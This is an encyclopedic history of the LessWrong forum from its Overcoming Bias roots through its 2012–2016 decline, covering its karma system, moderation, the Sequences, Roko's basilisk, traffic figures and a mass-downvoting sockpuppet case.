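# The history of LessWrong as a discussion platform, 2006 to 2026

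## What LessWrong is and who the main actors are

LessWrong is an internet forum about human reasoning and, increasingly, about artificial intelligence (AI). Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, founded it in 2009 for the readers he had gathered on an earlier blog, Overcoming Bias. The forum drew a large following, declined in the mid-2010s and recovered after 2017 under a small paid staff. The staff now work as a nonprofit called Lightcone Infrastructure. Anyone can read the site without an account, and donations pay for it.

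On the welcome page, LessWrong's staff describe the site as a forum and community for improving human reasoning and decision-making. Eli Rose, a grantmaker who assessed the site for one of its main funders, called it the main place on the public internet for in-depth discussion of subjects such as research agendas in AI safety. Lightcone Infrastructure reprinted Rose's comment in its December 2025 fundraising appeal, as part of a selection favorable to the site, but Rose also reported feeling no personal debt to LessWrong and little affinity with its "vibes".

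### What a visitor finds on the site

Most of the writing is in posts, which are essays of any length on almost any subject. Comments are threaded, with each reply indented under the comment it answers, so several arguments can run side by side under one post. Quick takes are for thoughts too short or too rough for a post. A user has one page for them, where only that user can start a thread but others can reply. *Raemon's Shortform* (Raemon, 2017) is an early example, a page for "short, sometimes-half-baked posts" that, if written up in full, might only become longer than they needed to be. Raemon is the username of Raymond Arnold, one of the site's developers.

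Readers vote posts and comments up or down, and the staff ask them to vote up what they want to see more of and down what they want to see less of. An item's karma is the total of its votes, and a user's karma is the total for everything they have written. Users with more karma have heavier votes, and anyone can cast a strong vote, which counts for more, by holding the button down. A post's score is therefore usually higher than the number of people who voted for it. In 2022 the staff added a separate vote on comments for agreement and disagreement, which doesn't affect karma. This lets readers vote up a good argument even if they think its conclusion is false.

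What appears on the frontpage depends on both staff and software. Moderators classify posts as either frontpage posts or personal blogposts. Frontpage posts should be relevant to the site's main interests, not depend on the week's news, and be written to explain rather than persuade. Personal blogposts, which include most political quarrels and discussions of the community itself, appear on the frontpage only for readers who change a setting. Moderators also pick about three frontpage posts a week as "curated" and email them to a list that had more than 30,000 subscribers in January 2025.

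Within those limits, a formula ranks recent posts by karma and age. In 2025 the developers added a feed meant to show each reader writing they would like, both new and from the archive. Oliver Habryka, who leads Lightcone Infrastructure, had found the old list of recent comments inadequate even for someone who reads LessWrong for about two hours a day, as he does. But in Lightcone's appeal he called the feed's algorithm "kind of janky" and complained that it showed too many old posts.

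LessWrong screens new users more strictly than most forums do. Moderators read every first post and comment before it goes live, according to the New User's Guide by the site's lead administrator. They put rejected submissions on a public page, without the username, so that others can check their decisions. They apply the strictest standard to newcomers who write about AI. Users can moderate the comments on their own personal blogposts once they have 50 karma, and on their own frontpage posts once they have 2,000.

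The site also has a library, whose main work is the Sequences, an ordered series of about 700 essays on reasoning that Yudkowsky wrote between 2006 and 2009. An edited book from 2015, *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, kept about 400 of them, and a selection for beginners has 50. Regular users expect others to know the main ideas, much as people at a mathematics conference expect each other to know calculus. The guide on LessWrong includes Yudkowsky's 2014 estimate that 60 per cent of the ideas are standard positions, 25 per cent could be found elsewhere with some hard looking, and 15 per cent are original.

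### Rationality, and the causes around it

According to the lead administrator's guide, LessWrong users call one way of reasoning more "rational" than another if it leads more often to true beliefs and good decisions. The word describes a process, so a person can reason well and still be wrong on a given occasion. Users like to state beliefs as probabilities, say what evidence would change their minds, and admit mistakes openly. They often call themselves Bayesians, after Bayes' theorem, which gives the correct way to revise a belief in probability theory. Under the theorem, an observation supports a hypothesis if it was more likely to occur if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

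The rationalist community is the network of people, online and in person, that grew up around LessWrong and shares this interest. It extends beyond the site, with its own blogs, local groups and shared houses, and some members rarely post on LessWrong. The name "rationalist" is more modest than it sounds, because people use it as a shorter form of the guide's preferred term, "aspiring rationalist".

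Effective altruism is a separate movement with many of the same members. Its followers try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers, using evidence and argument. Their discussion site, the EA Forum, runs on software first written for LessWrong.

People in both groups worry about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. Many of them think advanced AI is the largest such risk. AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that reliably pursue the goals people intend, including systems more capable than the people who oversee them. AI safety is a broader term that also covers misuse and accidents.

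LessWrong's connection to AI goes back to its founder, Yudkowsky. According to the guide, one of his "ulterior motives" for starting the site was to help people think about AI by training them in rationality. The welcome page describes the present staff as predominantly motivated by trying to make the outcome of powerful AI good, though it also explains how to filter AI posts out of the frontpage.

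### The people

Yudkowsky was writing about superhuman AI in the 1990s. Besides the Sequences, he wrote *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel-length fan fiction published in instalments from February 2010 to March 2015. It brought many readers to the site. In 2025 he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the danger of AI.

Robin Hanson, an economist, started Overcoming Bias, and he and Yudkowsky were its principal authors. When Yudkowsky moved to LessWrong, Hanson kept Overcoming Bias as his own blog.

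Scott Alexander, an American psychiatrist writing under a pen name, became a regular contributor shortly after LessWrong opened, according to the EA Forum. In February 2013 he started his own blog, Slate Star Codex, which was succeeded by Astral Codex Ten. He is the best-known of the writers and readers who left LessWrong from about 2012 for blogs, social media and organisations, a group users call the diaspora. LessWrong's library still includes a collection of his essays, *The Codex*.

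A different group revived the site. Anna Salamon, a founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, began the effort in 2016 with a long-standing user who posts as Vaniver. Habryka then led the team that rebuilt the site in 2017. Ben Pace and Raymond Arnold worked with him from the early days of the new site as developers, moderators and frequent writers. Ruben Bloom, who posts as Ruby, joined them later and wrote much of what the site says about itself, including the short history that LessWrong published in 2019. Several of the people who explain the site's past also ran it, so their judgements of its success need outside evidence.

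### The organisations

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky's AI safety organisation, is the oldest organisation involved. It began in July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Yudkowsky set up LessWrong in 2009 under the institute's ownership.

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) grew out of the LessWrong community. Its founders filed the paperwork in July 2011 and announced the name the following spring. CFAR teaches reasoning techniques at workshops. For some years it was also the fiscal sponsor of the rebuilt LessWrong, meaning that it received donations for the project, which had no charitable status of its own. In *Lightcone Infrastructure*, on the funding site Manifund, Habryka announced a new nonprofit that would end this dependence and take many of the staff with it.

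That nonprofit is Lightcone Infrastructure. The team took the name Lightcone in 2021, while still under CFAR. Besides LessWrong, it runs the AI Alignment Forum, a site for alignment researchers. Posts there also appear automatically on LessWrong, with a second karma score that counts only the votes of the Alignment Forum's members. Lightcone also owns Lighthaven, a campus of about 30,000 square feet in Berkeley, California, which it rents out for conferences and residencies. It designs websites for others, including the one for *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 413*, Scott Alexander introduced Lightcone as the group that "does the hard work" behind many of the community's resources.

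The two most important grantmakers are the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025. SFF recommends grants, largely of money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Lightcone receives SFF grants and also helped build the software SFF uses to allocate them. Coefficient Giving was once a major supporter. Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support 2023* (2023) describes a recommended $2.96 million over two years, including a $370,000 "exit grant" for work other than LessWrong and new projects. Coefficient Giving has since stopped funding Lightcone.

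### A short chronology

Accounts disagree on the month LessWrong began because it opened in steps. Rice's *Timeline of the rationality community* says the domain name was registered in December 2008, a test version was running by 26 February 2009, and ordinary users could post from 5 March. The peak and decline are harder to date. LessWrong's wiki page on its own history puts the height of activity in 2011 to 2013 and the low point in 2016 and 2017. The 2019 history places the steady decline in 2015 and 2016.

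| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2006 | Hanson starts Overcoming Bias, with Yudkowsky as the other main author. |
| February to March 2009 | LessWrong opens, with Yudkowsky's earlier posts as its first content. |
| 2012 | Traffic peaks, in a period when the site reaches more than 15,000 page views a day. |
| About 2013 | Many core members stop posting on LessWrong. |
| 2015 | Activity falls, and one proposal is to close the site. |
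| 2016 | Salamon, Vaniver and others begin a revival. |
| September 2017 | Habryka's team opens LessWrong 2.0, on new code, to public testing. |
| March 2018 | The new site launches in full. |
| 2018 | The same team starts the AI Alignment Forum. |
| 2021 | The team takes the name Lightcone. |
| Late 2026 | Lightcone runs LessWrong, Lighthaven and a new platform for grants. |

The new platform is Lightcone Commons, which lets donors compare applications, get advice from paid evaluators and share the cost of projects that several of them want to fund. Its first round of grants had been decided by late 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger whose work also appears on LessWrong, made the platform a focus of his advice to donors on 1 December in *Giving Tuesday* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The forum is now one part of a larger enterprise, though Habryka still places it first. Its traffic in 2025 was the highest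 Lightcone had recorded.

### What a forum needs

A forum depends first on its writers. LessWrong had the unusual advantage of starting with hundreds of Yudkowsky's essays for people to read and argue about. Writers want readers who will reply to them. An author whose readers will follow them to a blog, as Alexander's did, has less reason to stay.

The site also needs someone with recognised authority to step in when users abuse the votes or quarrel over what belongs there, and that person needs suitable software to enforce decisions. In 2014 a moderator banned a user for voting down other people's comments en masse, but five months later the same person had apparently returned under another name.

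Before 2017, LessWrong relied on volunteers for its development, according to the 2019 history on the site. A full-time team made much more work possible, but its salaries have to come from donations because the site has no revenue. Lightcone Infrastructure estimated that it needed about $2 million in donations for all its work in 2026, with staff salaries the largest expense.

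## From a group blog to a forum, 2006 to 2012

LessWrong grew out of SL4, a mailing list that disappointed its founder, Yudkowsky. The first message went out on 6 February 2000, according to the *Timeline of the rationality community*. Yudkowsky created the list for people interested in superhuman AI, existential risk and transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome the limits of human biology. The name stood for "Shock Level Four", the top of a scale he had devised for how startling an idea about the future is. In *Fwd*, an email from about September 2000, Yudkowsky offered to move an exchange about a worldwide online marketplace to SL4 and to pass it on to Robin Hanson, with whom he would share a blog six years later.

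On SL4, Yudkowsky often complained that the other members could not think in ways he considered obviously rational. According to LessWrong's wiki page on its history, he tried to teach them Bayes' theorem, failed, and then went largely quiet to work on AI safety by himself. When that research went more slowly than he wanted, he turned to teaching the reasoning skills he thought it required. He hoped to build a culture that could continue without him and supply new researchers, so that he could return to the research. The wiki may make his plan seem tidier than it was, but its account fits his next project, which was closer to a course than a blog.

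### Overcoming Bias and the Sequences

Overcoming Bias seems to have published its first post on 20 November 2006. Three days later, *Transhumanist philosophers want to help you overcome your biases* (2006), a short notice on another blog, described it as a public forum and part of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre on large-scale risks to humanity. The notice quoted Hanson's statement of purpose, in which he wrote that people's minds bias their beliefs through overconfidence and wishful thinking, and also tend to convince them that they have already corrected for this.

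An early snapshot of the blog listed 21 contributors, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the economist Justin Wolfers. A few dozen people eventually wrote for it, according to Overcoming Bias' *About* page.

Yudkowsky set himself a pace of one post a day. In a 2014 comment under Alexander's *Five Years and One Week of Less Wrong* (2014), he called the result "a massive braindump" and said his greatest fear at the start had been that he would not keep up the pace. He had no time to bring each essay to journal standard, and he still thought in 2014 that a perfectionist would have written nothing.

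At this pace, an argument with many steps had to run over days or weeks. Each post linked back to the ones it relied on, so a reader could start at any essay and find others through its links. One reader in 2008 praised these "heavy link-backs" and the chance to follow "the rabbit trail back in time". Several others said they could not keep up, and one asked for a table of contents. Another had spent two weeks of free time reading the archive straight through.

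Some readers began to make study aids. In April 2009, Zahra (2009) started *Overcoming Bias Summaries* to reduce each of Yudkowsky's posts to one sentence, and hoped someone would do the same for Hanson's. On the site's wiki, PeerInfinity, Unnamed and Wellthisisaninconvenience later summarized a whole year of posts in *Less Wrong/2009 Articles/Summaries*.

The starting point of the Sequences is experimental psychology. Yudkowsky (2009), in *About Less Wrong*, wrote that research on heuristics and biases, the mental shortcuts people use and the errors that follow, had exposed dozens of major flaws in human reasoning. Probability theory and decision theory show what better reasoning would look like. Several of the essays he recommended to newcomers draw out what this means in practice:

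- A belief should tell its holder what to expect to see. If it rules nothing out, it is not doing any work.
- Probability describes a person's uncertainty about the world. A coin that has already landed is either heads or tails, whatever odds an observer gives.
- If someone picks a conclusion first and then collects arguments for it, the arguments say nothing about whether it is true.
- Learning about biases can make a person reason worse, if they look for the biases only in people they disagree with.

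Longer series on evolution, language, quantum physics and ethics apply the same habits to larger subjects. They lead towards Yudkowsky's view that a very intelligent machine need not share any human values.

*Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*, from August 2007, is a good example of the method. Yudkowsky takes a case from the psychologist Robyn Dawes. In February 1942 Earl Warren, then California's attorney general, testified about the supposed danger of a secret network of Japanese American saboteurs. A questioner pointed out that no sabotage had occurred, and Warren replied that this was the most ominous sign of all because it suggested the saboteurs were waiting for the right moment.

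Yudkowsky grants that a real network might wait. But if there is no network, an absence of sabotage is even more likely, so the quiet has to count against Warren's hypothesis, at least a little. In symbols, let H be the hypothesis that the network exists and E the observation of sabotage. If P(H|E) is greater than P(H), then P(H|not-E) must be less than P(H). The reason is that P(H) is an average of the two conditional probabilities, weighted by how likely E and not-E are:

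P(H) = P(H|E) × P(E) + P(H|not-E) × P(not-E)

If one of the two lies above the average, the other has to lie below it.

To take some invented numbers, suppose an observer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the network exists, a 60 per cent chance that a real network would have struck by now, and a 5 per cent chance that sabotage would have happened without one. By Bayes' theorem, a quiet period lowers the probability of a network from 50 per cent to about 30, whereas sabotage would have raised it to about 92. Yudkowsky distinguishes weak evidence from proof, and the quiet did not prove that there was no network, but it should have made Warren less confident that one existed, and he became more confident.

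The next day's essay, *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, turned this into a general rule. Before seeing the evidence, a person cannot expect it to move their belief in a particular direction on average. In the example, a 32.5 per cent chance of the belief rising to 92 per cent balances a 67.5 per cent chance of it falling to 30 per cent. Anyone who can explain every possible observation as support for their theory has broken the rule.

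None of the mathematics was new. Alexander wrote in a 2014 essay that the Sequences had shocked and excited him when he first read them, after taking a philosophy degree with high honours. But when he and others in the community reread them, everything seemed obvious. A commenter thought that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's work would take a reader about 70 per cent of the way through the psychology. Yudkowsky replied that choosing what to write up and what fits together was a kind of originality.

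That choice probably mattered more for the community than the originality of any single idea. Thousands of people had read the same examples and learned the same names for mistakes, so they could argue without first explaining the basics. Some of the examples are now doubtful because psychologists later failed to reproduce several well-known findings of the period, but the arguments from probability theory do not depend on those findings.

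### The split of 2009

By late 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky, the blog's two main authors, both wanted to write less. But first they had a disagreement to settle about whether an AI could improve itself very quickly. They argued about it on the blog in November and December, often replying directly to each other. For example, Yudkowsky wrote "Whence Your Abstractions?" in reply to Hanson's "Abstraction, Not Analogy".

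On 17 November 2008 Yudkowsky asked readers what should happen to the blog afterwards. The blog was getting more than a quarter of a million page views a month. In his post, *Whither OB*, he offered three possibilities: find about seven good authors who would each write once a week; open a community site where anyone could post, readers voted and editors promoted the best pieces; or stop and keep the archive online.

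Yudkowsky favoured keeping Overcoming Bias, with fewer posts, and adding a new site beside it. As evidence that readers could contribute, he pointed out that the blog's most popular post, "My Favorite Liar", was by Kai Chang rather than by him or Hanson. It was about a professor who put one false statement into every lecture. The Future of Humanity Institute and the Singularity Institute had offered to pay for software if necessary. Yudkowsky also wanted the software to help readers find each other and meet in person.

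Many of the replies were sceptical. One reader called the blog "the 'Robin and Eliezer show'" and doubted that it could survive without them. Others warned that voting on sites such as Digg and Reddit produced groupthink, and that only good human moderators kept a forum usable. Another thought any system with tiers would turn into a competition for status. But some readers had questions or ideas of their own and nowhere to post them, because anything past the first page of comments disappeared from view. One suggested adapting Reddit's code, which had recently become open source.

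Yudkowsky's team built LessWrong on Reddit's code. In January 2009 the plan was still to keep the two sites together, with LessWrong as the open section and Overcoming Bias as the front page for LessWrong's best posts. Further talks with Hanson and Bostrom changed the plan, and the two became sister sites that linked to each other in their sidebars. Hanson then wrote Overcoming Bias alone, apart from a period in 2012 and 2013 when three others joined him.

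Sources disagree about when LessWrong opened because it opened in stages. Yudkowsky's page describing the site is dated 23 February 2009, three days before the test version, on which only administrators could post. On 5 March, *Posting now enabled on Less Wrong* announced that anyone with 20 karma could publish. Sources therefore tend to give February if they treat the site as software and March if they treat it as a community. Posts imported from Overcoming Bias add to the confusion because they kept their original dates, which go back to 2006.

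On that first day of open posting, some readers asked why two sites were necessary. The earliest posts were mainly by Hanson and Yudkowsky, with one by Steve Rayhawk and Anna Salamon, who would help to revive the site seven years later. Between 12 and 14 March, at least seven other people published posts, including Scott Alexander. Yudkowsky had saved a last series, on how to build communities of rationalists, for the new site, so he was still the main attraction while the other authors were getting started.

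### How LessWrong 1.0 worked

Trike Apps, a web development company, built, hosted and maintained LessWrong. It based the site on a fork of Reddit's code, a separate copy that it could change, and asked for Python programmers to volunteer. Reddit's software already let users vote on posts and reply to one another in threads, but Reddit was mostly for sharing links, so Trike had to add a place to write essays.

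The system used karma to decide who could do what. By the time the site had settled down, its rules were these:

| Action | Rule |
|---|---|
| Publish in Main, the site's principal blog | 20 karma |
| Publish in Discussion | 2 karma |
| Vote on a post in Main | The author gains or loses 10 points |
| Vote on a post in Discussion, or on any comment | The author gains or loses 1 point |
| Vote down | Up to a total of four times the voter's own karma |
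| Comment at −3 or lower | The site hides it from most readers unless they click |

Newcomers had to write comments that people liked before they could publish an essay or downvote anyone. The limit on downvotes worked against accounts created to cast them, but it did little to restrain established users. Someone with 5,000 karma could cast 20,000 downvotes, which helps explain how one person could use them to harass others in 2014.

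Editors chose which posts to "promote" to the front page, and they looked for substantial new content, clear argument and good writing as well as popularity. Moderators could remove off-topic posts, including posts on AI, which Yudkowsky kept off the site at first.

In its first year the site had only one kind of post, and people put smaller questions into a monthly "open thread". By the *Spring 2010 Meta Thread* (2010), these threads were reaching the limit of 500 comments that the software could show at once, and Yudkowsky wanted a new thread whenever one came close. Later that year Trike opened a separate Discussion section for topics that were not ready or not suitable for Main. In the comments on the announcement, *New discussion section on LessWrong*, one user saw no reason for open threads to continue, and another wrote "Just give us a proper forum already!" A Trike developer who was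 asked for a small change to the comment feeds replied by asking how it ranked against the other work the company had no time to do.

The split into two sections made posting in Main riskier. Each vote, up or down, counted ten times as much there, so an essay that ended five votes down lost its author 50 points in Main and five in Discussion. A moderator could also move it out of Main. One user complained that people had become reluctant to post in Main unless a moderator promoted them. When the early EA Forum considered a similar division, *Minor updates*, a post by one of the forum's organisers, called the distinction "one of the most hated features" of LessWrong and argued for a single forum.

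### Roko's basilisk

Yudkowsky's best-known act as a moderator was deleting a post that a user called Roko published on 23 July 2010. Roko argued that a future superintelligent AI, built to carry out what humanity would want if it had thought things through, would do so much good that it would have a reason to want to exist sooner. He suggested that it might therefore commit itself to punishing people who had known about existential risk and had not given all their spare income to reduce it.

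An AI cannot change the past, so the threat works only under an unusual theory of decisions. Yudkowsky had proposed one in which an agent considers how its choice is connected to other agents' predictions of it, even when neither causes the other. Under that theory, a person who could accurately predict the AI's punishment might feel pressured by it in advance. Roko was arguing against building this kind of AI, though many later accounts claimed the opposite.

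Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot, deleted the post with its comments, and banned the subject. He wrote at the time that he wanted to avoid giving any future AI a motive for blackmail and to spare people nightmares. Roko said one person at the Singularity Institute had already had such nightmares. Yudkowsky later said that he had "very foolishly yelled" at Roko. By his account, he thought the original scenario was obviously wrong but feared that some variant might work.

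The Alignment Forum's wiki article *Roko's basilisk* reports that LessWrong users generally rejected the argument. They objected that once the AI exists, punishing people for past decisions would only waste its resources. However, at least one user who had read the post defended its removal as a precaution. The ban stopped people on LessWrong from explaining their views, and RationalWiki, a site critical of them, became the main source on the affair. In 2014 the magazine *Slate* presented the basilisk as something at least some members believed in.

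*A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* said in 2015 that the ban was no longer in effect, and put much of the blame for the story on the site's own moderation. It also noted that nobody had produced an example of anyone using the argument to raise money. Insiders wrote these accounts about a thread Yudkowsky had deleted, so outsiders cannot easily check how its first readers reacted. Even so, the critics' main evidence for widespread belief in the argument was the ban itself.

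### Where the new readers came from

Starting in February 2010, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* presented the ideas of the Sequences in a story that people could enjoy without any interest in probability. It is unclear how many of its readers became LessWrong users. When Yudkowsky's institute asked its donors, four of those who gave more than $3,000 in 2013 said they had first come across the institute through the novel.

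The figures for the site itself are better. *LessWrong analytics (February 2009 to January 2017)* reports 52.2 million page views in 19.7 million visits and lists the twenty most viewed posts. The table shows the top ten by unique page views, which count a page once per visit even if the visitor reloads it.

| Post | Unique page views | All page views |
|---|---|---|
| How to Be Happy | 482,000 | 551,000 |
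| How to Beat Procrastination | 342,000 | 378,000 |
| The Best Textbooks on Every Subject | 233,000 | 266,000 |
| Do you have High-Functioning Asperger's Syndrome? | 168,000 | 188,000 |
| Superhero Bias | 154,000 | 169,000 |
| The Quantum Physics Sequence | 130,000 | 157,000 |
| Don't Get Offended | 128,000 | 681,000 |
| Bayesian Judo | 126,000 | 140,000 |
| 9/26 is Petrov Day | 115,000 | 121,000 |
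| An Alien God | 113,000 | 125,000 |

"Don't Get Offended" had the most page views, but it averaged about five per visit, while the others averaged little more than one. Something other than ordinary reading, perhaps an automated program, probably inflated its total.

None of the top four is about AI, and their titles look like things people type into a search engine when they want help. This suggests that visitors found them through search, but the list only counts views and doesn't show how visitors arrived. The first three are by Luke Muehlhauser, who wrote long surveys of the scientific literature on practical questions and became head of the Singularity Institute in 2011.

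Ten of the full twenty are by Yudkowsky, who had published them all on Overcoming Bias before LessWrong opened. Years later, these essays were still attracting readers, alongside newer posts with a broader appeal. But the twenty posts together account for only about 7 per cent of all page views. Most of the reading took place in thousands of less popular posts, on the front page and in the comments.

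By 2012, when traffic began to fall, other writers had added a good deal to what Yudkowsky started. Alexander's essay lists much of it. Users spent a long time discussing akrasia, the failure to do what one has decided is best, and why tiny inconveniences stop people from acting. They worked out competing theories of decision-making in public. In December 2009 Allan Crossman called parapsychology "the control group for science". He reasoned that if telepathy doesn't exist and careful experiments still find it, then the ordinary methods of science must produce false results at a similar rate. Most of the public had not yet heard that many published findings might be wrong.

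Alexander thought that all this had "really, really added up" over five years, but that LessWrong had never reached "the insight-a-minute pace of the Sequences".

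## The loss of writers and readers, 2012 to 2016

LessWrong's traffic began to fall in early 2012 and was still trending downward almost five years later. The Google Analytics figures in *LessWrong analytics (February 2009 to January 2017)* end with a small rise that began with the revival effort of late November 2016. The total of 52.2 million page views is an average of about 18,200 a day over the whole period. This average exceeds the "over 15,000" a day that the site's wiki page, *History of Less Wrong*, gives for the peak, so the real peak must have been higher. Google partly estimates such totals from samples, so they are not exact.

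### Dating the decline

Insiders date the decline to various points between about 2013 and 2016. According to the wiki page, many core members left around 2013, while the history that LessWrong published in 2019 places the decline in 2015 and 2016. According to another wiki page on LessWrong, the site's first era wound down in 2014, mainly because Yudkowsky and other leading writers had left.

The number of new posts seems to have started falling before traffic did. *[Meta] The Decline of Discussion* (2014) charted posts with positive karma in the Discussion section, using data that a user called Alexandros had collected. Their number had been falling since 2011, though the trend over the latest year was less clear. The total karma users gave out each month had also fallen.

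The person who drew the charts wondered whether people were writing fewer but better posts, and concluded that they weren't, because the average karma per post had stayed about the same. This is a weak test, because a post of the same quality collects fewer points when fewer people vote, so a steady average could mean that readers liked the remaining posts slightly more. The steady average also gives little support to a commenter who felt that everything on the site had become worse but admitted that this might be nostalgia.

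Comments may have fallen more than posts over the longer run. In 2018 a user called Said published graphs of the site's activity, titled *History of LessWrong*. One reader thought the number of posts a day had held up reasonably well while the number of comments per post had slowly declined. This reader considered comments the better sign of the site's health. Another remembered getting hundreds of comments a day and having to write a program to keep up with them.

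The community's surveys give a different picture again. *This LessWrong Survey had the lowest turnout since Scott's original survey* lists the number of responses by the month in which the organisers reported the results:

| Results reported | Responses |
|---|---|
| May 2009 | 166 |
| December 2011 | 1,090 |
| December 2012 | 1,195 |
| January 2014 | 1,636 |
| January 2015 | 1,503 |
| May 2016 | 3,083 |

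Survey turnout rose by half between the end of 2011 and the start of 2014, while traffic and posting were falling. The 2016 figure is not comparable with the others, because the organisers also tried to reach people who had left LessWrong. The next survey got only about 300 responses.

These measures are consistent if different people left at different times. Casual visits and new posts declined from 2011 or 2012, many leading writers stopped around 2013, and a large group of committed readers stayed in touch until at least 2014. The 2019 history describes the last stage, when the loss was obvious enough for people to call the site dead.

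By late 2015 very few people were contributing much. That December Vaniver, who would soon help to start the revival, collected several users' complaints about the site. One user had found that only seven people earned more than 100 karma in the previous 30 days, and a score of 58 was enough to get into the top 15. An essay in Main with ten more upvotes than downvotes would have earned its author 100 karma, so hardly anyone was writing even one successful essay a month. Vaniver also noticed that every post promoted to the front page since April seemed to be news or an announcement.

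### Where the writers went

The most common explanation is that the best writers found other things to do. According to the wiki page, MIRI gained enough supporters for Yudkowsky to concentrate on AI research, CFAR developed its teaching mostly offline, and prominent writers started blogs where they didn't have to ask whether a subject belonged on LessWrong. A growing community in the San Francisco Bay Area also let people meet in person. One former contributor, who had left to work at MetaMed, a medical research company that recruited from the community, blamed the decline on "a sudden exodus of talent".

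The timing of the departures fits the decline fairly well. Muehlhauser, who wrote the site's most read posts, took over Yudkowsky's institute in 2011, CFAR took shape over the following year, and Alexander's blog opened in early 2013. Yudkowsky had finished the Sequences in 2009, but traffic grew for more than two years afterwards. The site could do without its founder's daily essays as long as people like Muehlhauser and Alexander were writing for it. When they left as well, nobody as productive replaced them.

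Alexander's blog, Slate Star Codex, opened a year after LessWrong's traffic began to fall, so it cannot have started the decline, but it did take over much of the discussion. *Your Review*, an essay about the people who comment on Alexander's blogs, shows that comments per post on Slate Star Codex rose sharply in 2014 and 2015 and peaked in April 2016, when LessWrong was close to its lowest point.

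A commenter on the 2014 charts described the move offline. People went to CFAR workshops, quickly made friends, and moved to the Bay Area, where they shared houses and started companies together. They kept in contact through Facebook, Twitter and private mailing lists. Once the community had become part of their ordinary lives, they had little need for what the commenter called an "awkward blog/forum-site". A newcomer who didn't know these people had to find and follow many blogs to read what had once been in one place.

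The contributor who had gone to MetaMed saw a more general danger in this. Successful people are tempted to retreat to a "VIP island" where they mostly talk to one another, and younger members then lose their role models, even if no one behaves badly. A community of thousands can do things that ten close friends can't, but it needs some of its successful people to keep giving it their time.

The losses of writers and readers then reinforced each other, because writers want an audience and readers go where the good writing is. A single very productive author can start a cycle of growth, as Yudkowsky and Alexander each did, and the departure of a few authors can reverse it.

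One of LessWrong's main sources of new readers also weakened. In the *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis* (2016), 542 respondents, or 26.4 per cent of those who answered the question, said they had found the site through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. Another 13.4 per cent had followed a link. The last chapter appeared in March 2015, and the lack of new instalments to bring readers back may have contributed to the slump of 2015 and 2016. The story's ending can't explain why the decline began three years earlier, and the survey figure doesn't show how many people arrived each year.

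### What people felt able to write

Vaniver suggested that there was only so much to say about rationality in 2012, and that once people had said it they did not know what should come next. Another contributor argued in 2016 that the standard for posts had risen. In 2011 a speculative post could get attention because the ideas were new to most readers. By 2016 readers had already seen the basic speculation, so a post had to be more substantial and took far more work to write.

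Even if the subject was used up, readers were still interested in this kind of writing. Many of them followed Alexander to a blog where he wrote about politics, psychiatry and whatever else he liked. A commenter in 2014 had recommended something similar for LessWrong. The commenter argued that Yudkowsky had already written the general essays on how to think, and that others should now write about subjects they knew and cared about, without worrying about whether these counted as rationality.

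The site's rules left users unsure whether effective altruism was a core subject, and whether a given piece belonged in Main, in Discussion or in an open thread. Vaniver thought this uncertainty caused people to write less, which brought fewer visitors, which led to still less writing. The timing supports part of this explanation, since the Discussion section opened in late 2010 and the charts show posting there declining from 2011. But the decline may also have been the end of an initial burst of posts in a new section.

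Users also had a norm of avoiding politics because they thought it made people reason badly. The norm was older than the decline, so it can't have started it, but it mattered more once writers had somewhere else to go. One user thought Alexander had moved to his own blog partly to write about politics. The 2014 charts post suggested allowing political subjects in Discussion, perhaps with a ban on discussing current politicians and governments. In reply, a commenter who enjoyed political discussion warned that this would attract people who cared about little else.

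Even writers who stayed within the rules often found the experience unpleasant. One user felt bad about publishing "How to enjoy being wrong" in Main because hardly any of the main replies were favourable, even though the essay had a clearly positive score. Another user, also commenting on *[Meta] The Decline of Discussion*, complained that a reply could earn more karma than the Discussion post it answered. The user estimated that a decent post took at least an hour to write and a good comment about ten minutes.

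Some readers thought the way people argued had changed. One remembered the early commenters as blunt and nitpicky but playful, and more interested in finding the right answer than in winning. This reader had liked being in a group that shared most of their basic beliefs, which may have made criticism easier to take. As newcomers with other views joined, the same bluntness could feel like hostility.

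Harsh criticism would be hard to remove without losing something useful. In *sunwillrise's Shortform*, a later user agreed with a well-known critic on the site that comment sections decline into mutual applause unless someone keeps making pointed and reasonable objections. The same post listed leading writers who had largely stopped posting, including Muehlhauser, who had not been seriously active for seven years. The evidence on harshness in the earlier period is mostly personal recollection. No one seems to have measured whether comments became more hostile in 2012, or whether writers who got hostile comments were more likely to leave.

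### One user and many accounts

The clearest case of abuse on LessWrong involved a user called Eugine_Nier. The *Timeline of the rationality community* dates the start of discussion about harassment by mass downvoting to 6 June 2014. After a disagreement, a user would find a few hours later that they had lost hundreds of points because one person had downvoted all their old comments. New users could easily mistake these downvotes for the opinion of the whole community.

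A moderator banned Eugine_Nier on 3 July. By December he had apparently returned as Azathoth123. On 23 December 2015 the moderators banned another account, VoiceOfRa, for the same behaviour. They later banned The_Lion and The_Lion2 and identified all of these accounts as his.

He also used false accounts (sockpuppets) to vote for himself. Downvoting required karma but upvoting did not, so new accounts could raise his score and therefore the number of downvotes he could cast. He also earned some karma by posting popular quotations in threads set aside for them. One user estimated that at least 20 people had tried to vote down one of his posts, which still ended at about +20.

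The moderators were poorly equipped to stop him. To check an accusation, they had to search the voting records by hand in a database whose structure few people understood. They were reluctant to ban anyone, and apart from spammers had banned fewer than one account a year on average. When a new user proposed turning off downvotes, others objected that this would make voting a popularity contest, but the administrators turned downvotes off in December 2016.

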